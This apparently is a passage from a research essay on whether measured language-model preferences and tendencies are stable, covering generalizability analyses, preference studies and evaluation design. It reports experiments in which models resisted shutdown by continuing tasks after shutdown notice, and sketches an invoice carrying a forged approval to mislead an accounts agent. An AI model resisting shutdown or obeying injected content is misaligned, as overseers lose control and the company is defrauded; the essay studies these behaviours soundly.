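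The reply can make stability trivial, because the choice of range can decide the result. Every tendency is stable if the range contains only one prompt, and hardly any is if the range includes "answer no to everything". As with prompt variants, the investigator should therefore declare the range before seeing the results and base it on something independent of those results, such as a log of real requests or a product specification.

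Once the range is declared, a claim about it can be tested and found wrong. Suppose the claim is that the accounts agent reports suspicious payments more often than not on more than 95% of the requests in the range. The investigator draws 59 new requests at random and runs each one often enough to tell whether its reporting rate is above one half. If at least 5% of requests in the range were exceptions, the chance of finding none among the 59 would be less than 5%, so finding none supports the claim at 95% confidence. An agent that leaves most approved payments unreported would probably fail this test if approvals were common in the range.

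The reply therefore answers the objection only for claims that specify a range of prompts. "This model is cautious" doesn't specify one, and in practice it usually means that the model was cautious on the prompts someone happened to try.

Even a well-supported claim about a random sample of requests may not hold for rare prompts, or for prompts chosen to break the tendency. Someone hiding a payment from the accounts agent might put a false approval in an invoice, which becomes part of the prompt when the agent opens it. If the company wants to know whether the agent can withstand this, the range of prompts has to include ones written to make it fail, and the average reporting rate matters less than whether any of them succeed.

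## How much of a reported preference or goal survives these checks?

Two studies from 2025 came to very different conclusions about how coherent language models' preferences are. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes and found coherent preferences, especially in larger models. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck had models weigh points in a game against penalties such as being shut down, and found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of the combinations of model and category they tested. Jason Hung compares the two studies in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (August 2026) and points out that they used different outcomes, models and prompts, any of which could explain the disagreement.

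### Five ways to measure the same preferences

Hung tested the same eight models on the same 15 outcomes and changed only the instrument, meaning the type of prompt and the scoring method. The outcomes bear on AI welfare and include shutdown, human oversight, repetitive work and losing memory between conversations. Each model responded to every outcome five times with each of the five instruments, at temperature 1.

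In one instrument, the model chooses between two outcomes, and in another it predicts which it would choose. Two more are "ramps", in which the model collects points but one option also carries a penalty. The score is the penalty level at which the model stops taking the points. One ramp describes the penalty in numbers and the other in words. In the last instrument, the model gives an exchange rate between two outcomes.

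These scores have different units, so Hung rescaled them to give each model the same average and spread on every instrument. Hung then used generalizability theory to divide up the variance.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Ranking of outcomes shared by all models and instruments | 17.9% |
| A model's own departures from that ranking, the same on every instrument | 2.7% |
| Departures that one instrument produces in all models | 29.7% |
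| Departures specific to one model on one instrument | 18.6% |
| Repeated runs | 31.1% |

The 2.7% and the 18.6% together make up the variance that distinguishes one model from another. Of this variance, 87.6% (calculated from unrounded figures) changes with the instrument. In 200 simulated datasets with no instrument effect, this share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%, so imprecise measurement alone doesn't explain the result.

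With five instruments and five repeats, the variance components give a generalizability coefficient of

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

Doubling the repeats would raise G only to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments. Hung also gives a G of 0.051 for studies with a single instrument, assuming one run per prompt. Unlimited runs would raise it only to 0.12.

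G measures how well the study distinguishes the models' profiles, so the ranking that all the models share doesn't count towards it. The five models in the main analysis had fairly similar profiles, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95, which left little to distinguish. A claim about how one model ranks the outcomes, whether or not other models agree, needs a different calculation, which treats the shared ranking as signal and treats departures that an instrument produces in all models as error. With the same variance components, this coefficient is 0.65, and about 11 instruments would raise it to 0.80.

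Even these figures are inflated, because some of the instruments nearly duplicate each other. Forced choices and self-predictions gave almost the same ranking (a correlation of 0.99), and the two ramps gave similar rankings (0.86). But the forced choices correlated at 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung acknowledges that a reversed scale in the verbal ramp could explain the negative figure. A complete reversal is unlikely, however, because correcting it would change the correlation between the two ramps from 0.86 to −0.86.

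The coefficient varied widely by outcome. It was 0.894 for human oversight, 0.769 for criticism, 0.305 for shutdown, and zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, memory between conversations and leaving a distressing interaction. A low coefficient doesn't always mean that preferences are unstable, because it can also occur when the models hardly differ. This was the case for running as several parallel copies, where the coefficient was 0.255. On weight deletion, the models differed a lot, but in different ways on each instrument.

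### Weaknesses of the five-instrument study

Hung collected the data in 102 minutes during a research sprint and used one wording for each instrument. Some of the 87.6% may therefore come from the specific wording rather than the type of instrument.

The analysis also requires a score in every cell, so it covers only GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Hung dropped Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes (a retrained Llama) because they gave too many answers that could not be scored. Claude refused 18.4% of the requests. Declining to compare outcomes may itself be a stable tendency, but this analysis cannot represent it.

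Rescaling also gives a model the same spread of scores on every instrument, even where the model barely distinguished between the outcomes. Gemini answered exactly zero to 96% of the exchange-rate questions, so rescaling stretched a few unusual answers into a full profile. This probably inflated the instrument effect but can't account for all of it. The share stayed between 81% and 93% with any one instrument left out, and between 78% and 93% with any one model left out.

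Hung gives no margin of error for the 0.348. The coefficient of 0.251 in *Safety Under Scaffolding* also came from five models, and its interval was very wide. Leaving out the test of sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) raised that estimate to 0.58, and a method that could include a sixth model gave 0.37. That study measured safety test scores, not preferences, so its interval can't be applied to Hung's figure. But its estimates show how much a coefficient based on so few models can depend on what the analysis includes.

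### Choosing a task and then doing it

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports more positive results. It tested 20 models from ten providers and reports stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks. The model names its choice on the first line of its answer and then has to do the task, whereas in most earlier studies models said what they would prefer but faced no consequences.

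In one experiment, models chose between two versions of a task, one with twice as many items as the other. For the same length of output, they were usually more likely to pick the shorter version of a tedious task, such as converting temperatures, than of a creative one, such as writing metaphors. A tendency to save tokens would not explain this difference. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, favouring explanations of concepts and avoiding ethical judgments and product recommendations. In a third, which used work tasks from nine industries, models preferred professional and technical work to real estate. The median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79 for question categories and 0.53 for industries.

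These patterns hold across many models and questions, but it is less clear that they would hold with a different prompt, because each experiment used a single template. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that the choice of prompt could activate or suppress each of the preferences it studied.

The order of the options also had a large effect. On the industry tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues randomised the order and removed the average effect of position from their preference scores, but not from their measure of coherence.

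That measure counts cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. More capable models had fewer cycles, which Wang, Lobanova and colleagues interpret as more coherent preferences. But sampling can produce cycles even when a model's underlying ranking is consistent. Suppose A leads B by 0.85 logits and B leads C by the same amount, so A leads C by 1.7. If the model makes each choice once at temperature 1, the three choices form a cycle 15% of the time. Doubling the gaps leaves the ranking unchanged but cuts this to 5%. The study also found that more capable models' choices were further from fifty-fifty, so the drop in cycles may largely be the same finding measured in another way.

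The most popular questions were in a category that Wang, Lobanova and colleagues call "leisure". To create them, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then had a language model invent questions that would lead to similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these to questions that people had posted on Quora. But a language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the rest, so the models could be preferring the writing style instead of the subject. Having a language model rewrite the human questions would help to settle this.

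### Cultural values and the missing neutral option

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether cultural values are a stable property of models. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions on topics such as the importance of religion, and reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries. Ordinary sampling noise doesn't explain the main results, because they ran the models at temperature zero and averaged three runs.

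Temperature zero may exaggerate these shifts, since greedy decoding can inflate differences between prompts.

In a second experiment, the models rated pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Khan and colleagues varied whether the models compared the letters or rated them separately, how many points the scale had, what role the models played, and whether they had to give reasons. They tested each of these four changes on six cultural dimensions, and 13 of the 24 tests were significant at the 1% level.

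Not all of these changes were as trivial as Khan and colleagues suggest. One of the roles was a hiring manager at an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", who might reasonably value long-term thinking more than a job applicant would. The role had its largest effect on that dimension. Asking for reasons had the largest effect of all, but the instructions put the reasons before the rating, while the answer template puts the rating first. The effect may therefore come from the extra text in the prompt and not from any reasoning.

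Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values the lives of people from some countries more than others. They asked it to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another, this time at temperature 1. GPT-4o favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, as in the earlier study, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that included it.

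Khan and colleagues conclude that answers like these depend largely on how the question is asked. But a model with a slight lean towards some countries could also produce both results, because it would reveal the lean when forced to choose and could still pick the neutral option when it was available. The four-point scale is a better guide to what the model does when it has to pick someone, and the five-point scale is better for when it can decline.

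Khan and colleagues draw more limited conclusions than their title suggests. They say that stability may hold in specific circumstances, and that their work does not show that evaluations of cultural values are fundamentally invalid.

### Do these studies contradict each other?

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they make different claims. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues mostly describe preferences that many models share, measured with one kind of instrument. Hung's main result is about the differences between models when the instrument changes. Both findings can be right, and in Hung's data the shared ranking accounts for almost seven times as much variance as the lasting differences between models.

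In Hung's study, engaging work had a coefficient of 0.624 and repetitive work had 0.460, both higher than the coefficient for shutdown. Preferences about tasks, which Wang, Lobanova and colleagues measured, may therefore be easier to measure than preferences about a model's own fate.

A preference can also survive rewording and still depend on how it is measured. Trhlik and colleagues note that preferences measured with forced choices stayed coherent when the prompts were translated into seven languages, the options were relabeled, or unrelated text was added at the start. But all of those prompts were still forced choices, and Hung's ramps produced a very different ranking of the outcomes.

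Nobody has tested whether models avoid tedious work regardless of how that avoidance is measured. The studies would contradict each other if that were the claim. Hung planned an instrument based on behaviour in a task but did not build it. It would have been the closest to the design of Wang, Lobanova and colleagues. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable method for economic preferences. It estimates the same parameters from fifteen choice instruments and from play in strategic games, and compares the estimates.

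### Resistance to shutdown

Some claims go further and attribute a goal to a model, such as keeping itself running. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models for resistance to shutdown, and Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes and reassesses their results. Each model worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, it received notice that running the command again would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

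Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task left the rate at 67%. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced the rate to 2%.

Sampling noise can't plausibly explain a fall from about 90% to 2%, but it might explain the fall from 72% to 67%. Thorstad doesn't give the number of runs, but with 100 runs per instruction, that 5-point difference would have a standard error of 6.5 points. o3 and GPT-5 therefore had a strong tendency to resist on the original prompt, and it nearly disappeared once the prompt included an instruction to comply.

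Thorstad accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but disputes that this shows future systems will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Resisting caused no significant harm in the experiment, which was a single study of a single task. Thorstad also argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, but this is true only for prompts that tell the model to comply. Without that instruction, three models resisted about nine times in ten, and operators may not always think to include it.

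Thorstad also cites a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which provides better evidence about the models' goals. The team added details to the request to comply. Resistance disappeared when three leading models learned that they could shut themselves down by continuing to run the command. It also disappeared when they learned that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system, which should have increased resistance in a model that was trying to survive. The results fit better with a conflict between instructions, in which the models had a task to finish and no clear reason to put shutdown first.

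### From a stable tendency to a goal

If a behaviour persists across repeated runs and reworded prompts, the model has a disposition to behave that way over the range of prompts tested. Saying that the model has a goal is a further claim about why it behaves that way. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues avoid making that claim by using "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose one thing over another.

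Some goal always fits a model's choices on a single prompt, because treating each option's logit as its value reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. The fit is therefore not evidence that the model has a goal. The values can be tested only by using them to predict choices on new prompts, as in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why goals are hard to infer even from many prompts. An agent acts on its goals and beliefs, so an observer who knows any two of its goals, beliefs and actions can often work out the third. Researchers can usually safely assume that animals have drives such as feeding and fleeing, and can then infer their beliefs from their actions. With language models, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and the beliefs can change with the prompt. Several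 combinations of goals and beliefs may predict the same behaviour, and Smith and colleagues suggest that there may be no fact about which is correct.

There may also be no goal. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that the owner opens the door when it whines. If the dog keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, a learned habit becomes more likely.

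The same kind of test works for language models. Suppose the accounts agent reliably stays silent about payments that the finance director has approved. The table gives three explanations for this and what each predicts in two new situations.

| Explanation for the silence | The approval was forged | The director approved the payment in order to steal from the company |
|---|---|---|
| The agent aims to please the director | Reports | Stays silent |
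| The agent aims to report improper payments and believes that approved payments are proper | Reports | Reports |
| The agent has no goal, and the word "approved" triggers silence | Stays silent | Stays silent |

These explanations all predict that the agent will stay silent about ordinary approved payments, so testing more of those payments can't distinguish between the explanations. The two new situations can, if the investigator runs each one many times and words it in several ways. Even then, the result only narrows the list of explanations. An agent that reports in both situations might care about improper payments, or it might have learned to respond to words such as "forged" and "steal".

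A stable tendency can also come from several sets of preferences at once. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's repeated choices may combine several rankings. Suppose that in each run a model follows one of three rankings with equal probability: A, B, C; or B, C, A; or C, A, B. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A in two thirds of runs each. These rates would stay the same over any number of runs, but no single ranking could produce them.

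Smith and colleagues take the practical view that a system has a belief or a goal to the extent that assuming so helps to predict what it does. An investigator who thinks the accounts agent is loyal to the director should therefore predict, before running the test, that the agent will stay silent about the theft. If the agent reports it, the loyalty explanation has failed, even if it fitted the earlier runs well.
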